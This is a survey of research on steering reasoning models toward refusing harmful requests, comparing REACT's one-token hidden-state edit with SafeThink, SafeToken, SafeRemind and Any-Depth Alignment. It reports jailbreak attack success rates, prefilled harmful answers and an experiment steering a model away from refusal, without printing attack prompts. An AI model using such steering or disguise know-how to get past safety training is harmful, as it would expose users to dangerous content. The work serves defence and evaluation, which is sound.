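Recording hidden states shows when a refusal becomes predictable, but to find out whether a particular state affects the refusal, researchers have to change it and see what the model writes next. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, added one vector to one hidden state near the start of a reasoning trace and let the model write the rest unaided. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and did most of their analysis on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which the opening sentence often determines whether it refuses requests that could go either way.

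They count the tokens of the trace from zero. On harmful requests, the 8B model nearly always opens in the same way:

| Position | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common token | "Okay" | "," | "so" | "I" | "'m" |
| Share of traces | 85% | 100% | 99.8% | 95% | 58% |

The main experiment edits the hidden state at t2, where the word is usually "so". The model has already written that word, so the earliest word the edit can change is the next one.

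### How REACT learns and applies the edit

The training material consists of 170 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe response that include a reasoning trace and an answer. Both responses address the same request, so differences in topic can't explain differences between their hidden states. The 8B model did not write all of these texts, so Zhang and colleagues ran them through the model to obtain its hidden state at each token.

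The vector starts as the average state at t2 in the safe traces minus the average in the unsafe ones, taken at layer 20 of 32. In 123 of the 170 pairs, the two traces begin with the same three tokens, so their states at t2 are identical and cancel out. The starting vector therefore comes entirely from the other 47 pairs.

Next, an optimiser adjusts the vector using 32 of the pairs. For each text, it adds the vector at t2 and measures how well the model predicts the rest of the reasoning. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

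N = −(1/n) Σ log p(next token)

Here n is the number of reasoning tokens after t2, and a lower N means that the model finds the text more probable. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, N is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. An edit that raises the second probability to 0.5 lowers N to 0.69. The optimiser minimises

loss = sN + λ‖v‖²/d

where s is +1 for a safe text and −1 for an unsafe one, v is the vector, d is how many numbers it contains, and λ is 0.01. Over 80 steps, the vector comes to make safe reasoning more probable and unsafe reasoning less so. The last term discourages long vectors. Without it, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss by making the unsafe texts ever less probable.

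REACT also has a gate, which decides whether to edit at all. Zhang and colleagues fitted it separately, on 900 requests, half of them harmful. The gate's direction w runs from the average t2 state for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. Each new state h receives the score

score = (h − c) · w

where c is the average over all the requests used for fitting. REACT edits only if the score reaches a threshold. They set this threshold on 180 requests held back for the purpose, allowing at most 5% of the harmless ones to trigger an edit. At that setting the gate caught 97% of the harmful ones.

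When a real request arrives, the model writes its first three tokens as usual. The gate scores the hidden state at t2, and if the score is high enough, REACT adds the vector once before the model continues. For the two smaller models, Zhang and colleagues capped the edit strength at 0.55 times the normal length of a hidden state, to match the scale of the 8B edit. This is a large edit, although it lasts for only one token.

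### Safety gains and unwanted refusals

The main test used 273 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, none of them used in training. Another 450 came from a pool derived from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied the training requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the trace and the answer separately. An output counted as fully safe only if it was complete and both parts passed. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored the answers to 500 harmless instructions for refusal and usefulness. The figures are averages over three runs of the 8B model.

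| Method | Fully safe, StrongREJECT | Fully safe, SORRY-Bench pool | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% | 91.96 |
| REACT | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% | 91.86 |
| REACT without the gate | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% | 87.35 |
| Gated edit at the end of the prompt | 71.31% | 69.85% | 5.47% | 91.80 |
| CAST, adapted | 65.08% | 70.00% | 5.47% | 91.80 |
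| AlphaSteer, adapted | 31.87% | 47.63% | 5.60% | 92.05 |

One edit nearly tripled the share of fully safe outputs on StrongREJECT. Most of the answers that became fully safe were plain refusals followed by an offer of lawful help.

Without a gate, the edit also doubled refusals of harmless requests. Across 1,500 answers to such requests, the unedited model refused 80 times, the model with the ungated edit 160 times, and the model with the gated edit 81 times. The gate left 1,430 of the answers unedited. In the two smaller models, the ungated edit raised refusals of harmless requests from 7.2% to 14.6% and from 9.0% to 15.8%, and adding the gate returned them to their original levels. Editing even a single hidden state can therefore damage neighbouring behaviour, and REACT avoids this mostly by leaving answers to harmless requests unedited.

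It is unknown how well the gate would do on harder requests. The 500 instructions are short, general tasks of 4 to 19 words, such as naming or describing something, and about a third refer to a text that the model never receives. None of them tests borderline requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless and are the most likely to confuse a gate trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also did not test mathematics or coding.

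*First Token Matters* gives some reason for concern. Yang and colleagues trained a special token to insert at the start of the reasoning trace, and they did test it on borderline requests. Their measure of over-refusal rose from 13.2 to 37.2 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the REACT experiments. A learned token differs from a vector, but both act at almost the same point and push towards refusal.

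Automated judges could also have inflated the safety gains. One person checked 100 pairs of outputs from each harmful set without relying on Llama Guard. On StrongREJECT, the share judged safe rose from 33% to 87%, which agrees well with Llama Guard's result. On the SORRY-Bench pool, it rose from 41% to 63%, a gain of 22 points compared with Llama Guard's 27. The benchmark's own scoring rubric gave a gain of about 23 points, so Llama Guard may slightly overstate the gain there.

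CAST and AlphaSteer are earlier methods for confining steering to the requests that need it, and SafeSwitch uses probes to decide when to switch to an output layer trained for refusal. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt all three on REACT's training data, so their scores don't show how well the published versions perform. SafeSwitch scored 41% on StrongREJECT, against 80% for REACT. SafeThink, which inserts corrective phrases into the reasoning, did better than REACT, at 88% to 80%, with similar results on harmless requests. However, it had an advantage because its monitor, Llama Guard, also scored the outputs. It also needed 15,810 calls to that monitor for 3,669 requests, whereas REACT needed one small calculation per request.

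The most informative comparison for timing is with an edit at the end of the prompt, before reasoning begins. REACT beat this edit by nearly 11 points, but that lead depends on how the prompt vector was initialised. An ungated prompt edit reached 59% when the optimiser started from the mean difference and 78% when it started from zero. In a separate run with gates on both methods, the prompt edit reached 74.4% and REACT 76.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −4 to +9 points. Waiting until the third token therefore has no clear advantage over editing at the end of the prompt.

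### Separating timing from the quality of the vector

Zhang and colleagues first compared positions by training a separate vector for each one. This mixes up two things, because an edit can fail either when the model is past changing or when the vector is bad. They then took the vector trained at t2 and applied it at nine positions in the 8B model, always at the same length. The table shows the change in fully safe outputs on StrongREJECT, in percentage points and without a gate:

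| Position edited | 1.5B, own vector | 7B, own vector | 8B, own vector | 8B, vector from t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | −0.2 | +9.3 | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| t1 | +12.0 | +14.3 | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| t2 | +17.8 | +38.7 | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| t3 | +12.5 | +36.9 | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| t4 | +4.6 | +11.6 | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| t5 | – | – | – | +39.0 |
| t6 | – | – | – | +8.3 |
| t7 | – | – | – | +10.9 |
| t8 | – | – | – | +12.2 |

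The last column shows that the 8B model can still change course at t3, because the vector from t2 works almost as well there. The original t3 vector does nothing at either position, so testing each position only with its own vector makes t3 look too late. Training at t3 is also unreliable. Three new attempts produced gains of 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points, whereas three at t2 all produced about 49.

With the vector and its length held constant, the gain is 27 to 55 points for edits at t1 to t5 and only 8 to 12 points for edits at t6 to t8. This is close to the test needed for the claim that earlier edits have larger effects, and the result supports that claim over this short range. Some of the decline may have other causes, though. A vector trained at t2 could work less well on later states, and a vector of constant length makes a smaller relative change to longer hidden states. The latest edit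 is at the ninth token, so the experiment doesn't show what the same edit would do after a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

Editing earlier does not always have a larger effect, since the edit at t0 was among the weakest. The next token was a comma in all 819 unedited traces, which leaves little room for an edit to change anything. In a related test on fixed texts, an edit of length 1 with the t0 vector shifted the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of about 0.000002, compared with 0.09 for the t2 vector at t2. The predictable comma can't fully explain the weak effect, because "so" followed it almost as reliably, yet the edit at t1 had the largest effect.

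Other kinds of edit can work at the first token. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues added a refusal direction only at the first generated token, and attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 7% in the same 8B model and from 49% to 15% in the 7B one. They edited every layer and used a small network to set the strength at each, while REACT edits one layer with a fixed vector. REACT's weak result at t0 therefore has more to do with its edit than with the position.

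To see whether the best position is a fixed number of tokens into the trace, Zhang and colleagues made the model start with one of three phrases and repeated the sweep:

| Forced opening | Fully safe before the edit | Fully safe after the best edit | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 83.4% | t1 |
| "First," | 64.2% | 76.4% | t5 |
| "Initially," | 65.5% | 80.3% | t5 |
| "First, let me think." | 78.3% | 85.8% | t9 |

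The edit worked best at the fourth token the model generated itself after each phrase, and at the second when there was no phrase. So the best position depends on the surrounding words, and a rule such as "edit the third token" would not carry over to a model that usually opens its answers differently.

The phrases were meant as neutral controls, but they had a large effect of their own. Starting with "First, let me think." brought the safe share to 78% without a vector, close to what REACT achieves. This left fewer unsafe outputs for the edit to improve. Even as a share of those outputs, the best edit gained less after a forced phrase (34% to 43%) than without one (77%). The gains after a forced phrase were so small that it is uncertain which token gives the largest one. After "First," editing the fourth token gained 12.2 points and editing the fifth gained 12.0.

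### Steering as a choice of word

An edit to a hidden state can act on later text through the next word or through the results stored for the edited position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering at a single token often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout an answer, but they did not separate these two routes. Zhang and colleagues did, by running each harmful request in four ways, three times each, for a total of 8,676 outputs:

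| Run | Hidden state at t2 | Next word | Gain, StrongREJECT | Gain, SORRY-Bench pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | unchanged | the model's choice | – | – |
| Full edit | edited | the model's choice | +50.67 | +27.33 |
| Word only | unchanged | copied from the full edit | +49.57 | +26.81 |
| State only | edited | copied from the run with no edit | −0.24 | +0.74 |

The model wrote freely from the next word onwards in all four conditions. Copying the one word reproduced about 98% of the gain. Editing the hidden state but keeping the original word did almost nothing.

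In a check of 272 pairs of runs, the edit changed the word in 256, always from "I" to "the", so "Okay, so I" became "Okay, so the". The experiment doesn't show why this matters, but the opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested on this model suggest a reason. After "the", the trace probably continues with "user", which presents the request as somebody else's, and openings of that kind mostly led to refusal. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* reports a related pattern, in which first-person framing makes a model first consider safety later.

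The steering vector in this experiment therefore works by making an unusual word, "the", likely after "Okay, so", and the model then continues as it normally would after that word. The unedited model writes "I" there in 95% of traces, so it would seldom produce the safer continuation without intervention. A developer could get nearly the same safety gain without a vector by inserting "the" directly. Training the vector was still useful for finding the word, which the loss does not specify.

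This account also makes sense of several results that would otherwise look unrelated:

- Halving or doubling the length of the vector hardly changed the outcome, with 76.6% to 79.7% of StrongREJECT outputs fully safe. Once the model has switched words, a harder push has little left to do.
- At full length, the plain difference between averages worked as well as the trained vector, at 81% and 79%. At half length it reached only 36%, while a vector trained for ten steps reached 80%. The training probably matters because it lets a weaker push change the word, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the word changed in these runs.
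- Editing at layer 9, 17, 20, 25 or 32 gave similar results. Layer 32 is the last, so an edit there can change the next word but leaves little or nothing altered for later tokens to draw on.

A further test, which held the later text fixed, supports the same conclusion. The disturbance from an edit at t2 almost disappeared within two tokens, with the KL divergence falling from 0.09 to 0.0002.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why a push would act like a switch. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, they argue that a model's layers draw nearby hidden states together into regions they call basins, so small disturbances tend to fade. A push changes the model's behaviour when it moves a state into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's state into a refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a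 harmless request, which again shows how easily a one-token edit causes over-refusal. However, Llama 3 8B Instruct is a chat model with no reasoning trace, and nobody has looked for a border between basins at the word "so".

The four-way test covers one position, one layer and one model. At t5, where the same vector still produced a gain of 39 points, it could work through a different word or through the stored results.

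If the effect depends on a habit of beginning with "Okay, so I", it should be smaller in models with other habits. Zhang and colleagues tried one model outside the DeepSeek family, Qwen3-8B, training new vectors for it and running each position once:

| Position edited | Fully safe before | Fully safe after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 80.59% | 86.45% | +5.86 |
| t1 | 76.56% | 80.95% | +4.40 |
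| t2 | 79.85% | 82.05% | +2.20 |
| t3 | 77.29% | 80.22% | +2.93 |
| t4 | 81.68% | 76.92% | −4.76 |

The changes are modest, and chance could account for most of them. The unedited model's scores should differ between rows only because of random sampling, and they range over 5 points, about as much as the largest gain. There was also no drop at t4 under the scoring rubric. Qwen3-8B was already safe about 80% of the time, so the test can't show whether the edit fails on this model or just has little room to improve it.

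There is also little evidence that the edit would work well in larger models. The edit at t2 helped the 1.5B model least, raising its share of safe answers from 10% to 28%, and the largest model tested has only 8 billion parameters. Large gains have so far appeared only in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

### Steering with and against the reasoning

The text carried nearly all of REACT's effect, but this isn't true of all steering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues steered the same 8B model away from refusal, at every token instead of one. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and varied what happened to its reasoning trace:

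| Reasoning trace | Steering | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | on | 39% |
| Removed | on | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | on | 94% |
| Reused from the steered run | off | 48% |

Steering had the least effect when the model had to answer from a reasoning trace it had written without steering, and the most when steering could also shape the reasoning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning reinforces refusal and partly counteracts the steering. This fits REACT's result that an edit has a larger effect before the trace has taken a direction, although Yang and colleagues compared whole stretches of text rather than single positions.

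The effect of removing the trace is harder to interpret because no run omits both the trace and the steering. A reasoning model made to answer without reasoning might comply more often even without steering, so part of the rise from 39% to 70% could be unrelated to steering. The steered results also varied by layer, and the reported figures are the highest, which makes steering look somewhat more effective than it would be at a layer chosen in advance.

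The reused trace contrasts most clearly with REACT: it kept about half of the effect of steering, whereas a single word kept 98% of REACT's effect. The most likely reason is that the steering lasts longer. Steering at every token also acts on the answer while the model writes it, and that part of the effect disappears when the steering stops. REACT's edit ends before the fourth token, so its effect must come from what it leaves behind. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also push the model in opposite directions on different requests.

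### Why the most readable state is not the best one to edit

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on unedited runs to predict whether the output would be unsafe. On StrongREJECT, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.648 at the end of the prompt to 0.714 at t2 and 0.750 at t4. The gain from the fixed vector, however, was 49 points at t2 and 27 at t4. A developer who chose the position with the best probe would therefore have made this edit at t4, where it worked less well than at t2.

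The fall in leverage is much better established than the rise in probe accuracy. With 272 examples, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, close to the difference between t2 and t4. On the SORRY-Bench pool, the AUROCs at these two positions were nearly the same (0.676 and 0.675). In a separate set of written texts, the average AUROC for the 8B model rose from 0.886 at t2 to 0.912 at t3 but had fallen to 0.862 by t7. Accuracy and leverage therefore peak at different positions rather than simply moving in opposite directions.

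The same appendix compares safe and unsafe responses to the same request, a test that was missing for the first-token probes. The 8B model generated 467 such pairs, of which 46 were used for the final test. A probe on the prompt scored exactly 0.5, as expected when both responses share a prompt, while a probe on an early reasoning state scored 0.70. Hidden states a few words into the trace therefore contain some information about whether a particular response will be safe. With only 46 test pairs, the score is a rough estimate, and it may reflect wording more than any judgement of safety. Classifiers that used only the length of the text or only the words in the trace scored 0.83 and 0.97 respectively, but a classifier that needs the whole trace can't guide an early edit.

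In other settings too, a probe can be accurate because of features that the model barely uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 9B into many features and removed some of them. They started from a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally large features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

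*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports the same split between layers. In models that handle several kinds of input, steering generally worked best in earlier layers than probing did, though one model, MiniCPM, responded best to late steering. The paper attributes the general pattern to steering working best while information can still change, before it is formed fully enough for a probe to read well. Something similar may happen as the model writes, with the outcome becoming easier to predict and harder to alter once the model has written a word that commits it to a course.

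Prediction can still help a developer choose which vector to add. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) argues that models represent what they are about to do separately from what is already in the text, and that features that predict future behaviour make better targets. But to find where to add the vector, the developer has to make the edit at each candidate position and let the model finish its answer.

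## Experiments that insert a token or phrase, early or late

REACT's edit worked almost entirely by changing one word, so a developer might insert text directly instead of using the vector. Researchers have tried this at positions from the start of the reasoning trace to 2,500 tokens into an answer.

### A phrase triggered by a monitor

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeThink in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* and tested it on six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text. After each reasoning step, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scores the reasoning so far on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score falls below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples three new candidates for the step.

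The researchers used GPT-4 to generate possible phrases from unsafe traces, then chose the one that best combined high safety scores with a small change in the model's predictions. Interruptions that don't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", weren't enough to bring the reasoning up to the threshold. Resampling without a phrase wasn't enough either, even when the best of 20 candidate steps was used. With the chosen phrase, two candidates were enough.

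On Hades, a benchmark that pairs harmful instructions with images, SafeThink cut the attack success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. The model's accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, barely changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how long the correction has to continue by letting SafeThink act only in the first m steps. In three model-benchmark pairs, attack success dropped steeply as m increased and levelled off by the third step, often by the second, so correcting the first one to three steps was enough.

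SafeThink could act from the first step in every run with steering. Because no run tested correction that started late, the results don't show that correction has to come early. The levelling off isn't evidence against late correction either, because the monitor stops triggering once the trace has become safe, and allowing it to act for longer then makes no difference. Each step is also a stretch of reasoning, not a token, so three steps may cover a good deal of text.

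### Why few steps can still mean a large change

Ghosal and colleagues argue that steering only a few steps preserves a model's abilities because it keeps the model close to its normal behaviour. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between steered and unsteered responses, which they bound by the sum of the divergences at the steered steps. Steering few steps means the sum has few terms, but the sum is small only if every term is small, and the results on Hades show that the terms can't all be small.

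The divergence between two distributions of responses is at least as large as the divergence between the probabilities of any outcome that depends on those responses. Here the outcome is whether the attack fails. The share of safe outcomes rose from 30.93% to 94.35%, so the total divergence D must satisfy

D ≥ 0.9435 × ln(0.9435/0.3093) + 0.0565 × ln(0.0565/0.6907)

D ≥ 1.052 − 0.141 ≈ 0.91 nats

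This minimum of 0.91 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) is the same however many steps SafeThink steers. If it steers only one step, that step has to supply all 0.91 nats, whereas thirty steps could supply about 0.03 each.

The figure of 0.91 nats covers three responses, because Ghosal and colleagues sampled three per request and counted an attack as successful if any was harmful. The minimum for a single response is therefore a third of that, or about 0.30 nats. If all requests were equally risky, the same results would mean that the share of single responses that were safe rose from about 68% to 98%.

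SafeThink is a defence, so it is meant to cause a large change in how the model responds to harmful requests. But because the change is large, the number of steered steps can't explain why the model keeps its other abilities.

Another gap in the argument is the assumption that the model returns to its ordinary behaviour when steering stops. The phrase stays in the trace, and every later step depends on it. In one published example, the phrase appears twice.

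If we count the inserted phrase as part of the response, the later steps follow the unsteered model, because the model is continuing the text it has. But inserting the phrase is itself a large deviation. If the unsteered model would write it at that point once in a thousand times, inserting it every time adds ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, to the sum. If we don't count the phrase, that term disappears, but the later steps differ from what the model would have written without it, and the sum omits those differences.

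Accuracy on harmless requests falls little, probably because the monitor does not trigger. When it never triggers, the response is exactly what the unsteered model would have written. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 makes the monitor trigger more often, and it lowered MathVista accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% in R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% in LlamaV-o1. Opening every trace with a safety phrase reduced average accuracy across the models from 63.5% to 60.9%, while SafeThink left the average unchanged to one decimal place.

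Ghosal and colleagues don't report how often the monitor triggered on maths problems, and that figure would test this explanation directly. MathVista is also easy for the monitor because maths problems rarely sound dangerous. The paper reports no test of over-refusal, and the comparison with REACT, which found little effect on harmless requests, also used ordinary instructions.

### One learned token at the start of the trace

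SafeToken, the learned token from *First Token Matters*, acts on every request, before the model has written any reasoning. Yang and colleagues chose this position because of what they call onset refusal collapse, a sharp drop in the refusal signal at the first generated token.

They found it by comparing reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extracted refusal directions from each chat model and scored both models by how far their hidden states pointed along those directions, averaged over the layers. On harmful requests, the two models had fairly similar scores during the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's fell.

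They measured the collapse by the change in the gap between the two scores:

R = (gap at the first generated token − gap at the last prompt token) / average size of the four scores

Suppose the chat model scores 4 at the end of the prompt and 5 at the first generated token, while the reasoning model scores 3 and then 0. The gap between them grows by 4, from 1 to 5. Dividing that increase by the average of the four scores, which is 3, gives an R of 4/3, or 133%. Over 100 harmful requests, R averaged 189% for the 8B reasoning model, 100% for a 14B model and 20% for a 7B model.

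The collapse is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Chat models tend to begin refusals with "I", while these reasoning models begin with "Okay" or "Alright", so part of the gap may reflect the different words. The 8B model's score also drops on harmless requests. The 7B model has by far the smallest collapse, yet it complied with more of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT than the 8B model (49% against 37%). The last layers favour "Okay" and suppress refusal words whether or not the model later refuses. The hidden state at this position can still predict whether it will refuse, as the first-token probes showed.

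When Yang and colleagues started the trace with the word "Safety", attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. The longer opening "Let's think about safety first." reduced it less, to 10.5% and 24.6%.

SafeToken replaces the word with a new token that has no meaning until it is trained. Yang and colleagues froze the model's weights and adjusted only the token's entry in the lookup table, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model. Training started from the entry for "Safety", used 1,000 examples and took minutes on one processor. In the results below, R1-8B and R1-7B are the two distilled models, and each cell gives the percentage before and after adding the token.

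| Test | R1-8B | R1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, StrongREJECT | 37.3 → 2.2 | 49.2 → 4.8 | 5.8 → 0.0 |
| Attack success, GCG (optimised strings added to requests) | 62.0 → 25.3 | 64.5 → 16.0 | 43.5 → 8.3 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 50.8 → 23.2 | 52.7 → 24.9 | 39.8 → 16.4 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 5.2 → 11.6 | 13.2 → 37.2 | 1.6 → 11.2 |
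| General knowledge, MMLU | 69.9 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 61.6 | 82.8 → 78.5 |
| Competition maths, AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 26.7 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 40.0 → 43.3 |
| Graduate-level science, GPQA | 46.0 → 42.9 | 52.0 → 51.0 | 53.5 → 46.0 |

SafeToken nearly eliminated failures on StrongREJECT but did less against the two kinds of disguised attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that disguised attacks interfere with an earlier step, the model's recognition of harm, so there is less of a refusal signal to preserve.

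The clearest drawback is over-refusal. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, R1-7B's refusals rose from about 33 to 93. The effects on ability are mixed and partly noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the apparent collapse in R1-8B is a difference of four problems and the gain in R1-7B is a difference of two. GPQA has 198 questions, which is also too few for a change of a few points to mean much. The drop on MMLU is more convincing because that test is far larger and all three models scored lower.

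Training a token isn't always worth the effort. On R1-8B, the trained SafeToken did better than the phrase "Let's think about safety first." on both StrongREJECT and over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the untrained phrase was almost as safe as SafeToken, with a StrongREJECT failure rate of 0.3%, and it caused less over-refusal (6.0% against 11.2%). The model also scored higher with the phrase than with SafeToken on MMLU (82.0% against 78.5%) and GPQA (61.1% against 46.0%).

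Yang and colleagues also trained a token to go at the front of the prompt, before the user's request. With the token there, R1-8B failed on 41.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 2.2% when the token was at the start of the trace. So an earlier position isn't necessarily better. But 41.9% is worse than the 37.3% without any token, which suggests that the training failed at that position. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for both positions, and other settings might have narrowed the gap. They didn't try the token later in the trace, so the comparison doesn't show whether the start of the trace is better than a later point in it.

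### A reminder timed by the model's confidence

In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) argued for waiting before intervening. They labelled the paragraphs of 87 reasoning traces from R1-7B and found text questioning whether a request was acceptable in 15% of the paragraphs that led to safe answers, compared with 4% of those that led to unsafe ones. Such text tended to follow points of low entropy, where the model's next-token prediction was relatively certain.

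Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and five equally likely tokens give 1.61. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has settled on a course. Their method, SafeRemind, checks the entropy at the end of each paragraph of the trace. The first time the entropy is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a reminder, and the model continues from there.

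The reminder is much longer than "Wait, think safely". It contains a question about whether the request is harmful, a list of 14 categories that the model must not help with, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough. Those categories closely match Llama Guard's, and Llama Guard also scored the answers, so the measured gains may be somewhat larger than they would be with another judge.

On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers from 53% to 90% in R1-7B and from 67% to 98% in R1-8B. With SafeRemind, R1-7B also answered safely 88% to 97% of the time under four kinds of attack that disguise the request. Here too, over-refusal increased, with R1-7B refusing 19.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 4.4% without the reminder. Its score on 500 maths problems fell from 88.4% to 86.2%.

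The evidence that low entropy marks the right moment is weak. Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, inserting the reminder when entropy was high. With a cut-off of 1.0, 86% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and the model refused 18.4% of harmless requests. The low-entropy rule gave 90% and 19.2%. With only 100 harmful requests, the four-point difference in safety could easily be chance. Raising the cut-off lowered both safety and over-refusal. Inserting the reminder only when entropy was above 2.0 brought over-refusal back to 4.4%, but only 57% of answers to harmful requests were safe. How often the reminder is inserted seems to matter more than how confident the model is at that point.

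SafeRemind's reminder isn't necessarily late either, because it can come as soon as the first paragraph ends. Kim and colleagues don't report how far into the trace it usually appears.

### Reopening the reply deep in an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested correction late in a harmful answer. They gave each model a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, written by a GPT model they had trained to comply. After 500 tokens of such text, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets.

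Their remedy inserts the formatting tokens that normally open the model's reply. About every 100 tokens, the program makes a temporary copy of the text, adds those tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses, the program returns the refusal and stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues unchanged. After 500 tokens of harmful text, this raised Gemma's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%. Without the inserted tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens of harmful text. With them, it was above 95% even after 500.

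These results show that a few inserted tokens can have a large effect even hundreds of tokens into an answer. This seems to conflict with REACT, where the effect of a fixed vector had shrunk by the seventh token. The likely explanation is that the formatting tokens recreate the start of a reply, where safety training taught the model to refuse. If so, distance from the start matters less than whether the surrounding text resembles a context in which the model would normally refuse.

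The method worked less well on R1-7B. Reasoning models usually open with "Okay" and some general reflection, so 20 tokens may be too few for a refusal to appear. A second version avoids the problem by applying a probe to the hidden states of the inserted tokens and stopping the answer if the probe detects harm. This version caught nearly all the harmful answers in every open model tested, including R1-7B, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

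Checking late also provides more evidence, because a harmful answer is harder to disguise than a harmful request. Immediately after the prompt, the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily, partly because the harmful requests were disguised. As the answer grew, the states at the inserted tokens separated more and more clearly.

The probe adds about as much work per check as generating one extra token. The version that writes a test continuation can add up to 20 tokens for every 100 generated. On XSTest, the continuation version flagged 6.2% of harmless requests and the probe flagged 0.4%. Gemma by itself refused 14.0%, but the two lower figures count only what the checks flagged, so they don't mean that the method reduces over-refusal.

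Both versions end the answer instead of steering it towards a safe one, and by then the user may already have seen some harmful text. In the tests with disguised requests, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if any check led to a refusal, however much the model had written before that. The tests of SafeThink and SafeToken were stricter because they measured the harm in the response itself.

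### Early and late correction at equal cost

None of these studies inserts the same text at many depths while holding the cost constant. Kim and colleagues came closest by placing their reminder at fixed points in R1-7B:

| Position of the reminder | Harmful requests with safe answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
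| Reasoning trace | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Final answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Timed by entropy | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

A reminder in the final answer, after the reasoning, was as effective on harmful requests as one in the reasoning trace, and it caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. But it reduced maths performance more, and the model refused 9.2% of the maths problems. Earlier correction therefore had no clear overall advantage. The reminder may be too forceful for a good test of timing, because it made almost every answer safe at two positions. Any difference in effectiveness between those positions would therefore be hidden.

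Ri and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They ran three existing defences on the same four reasoning models as in their probe experiments, with similar requests. SafePath-ZS opens the trace with "Let's think about safety first." SafeRemind, in their version, inserts a short question up to three times when entropy drops. PSR, short for progressive self-reflection, asks the model every 32 tokens whether its text is harmful, and rewrites those tokens if it answers yes. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests answered, then the percentage of harmless requests refused:

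| Model | No defence | SafePath-ZS (start) | SafeRemind (entropy drop) | PSR (every 32 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

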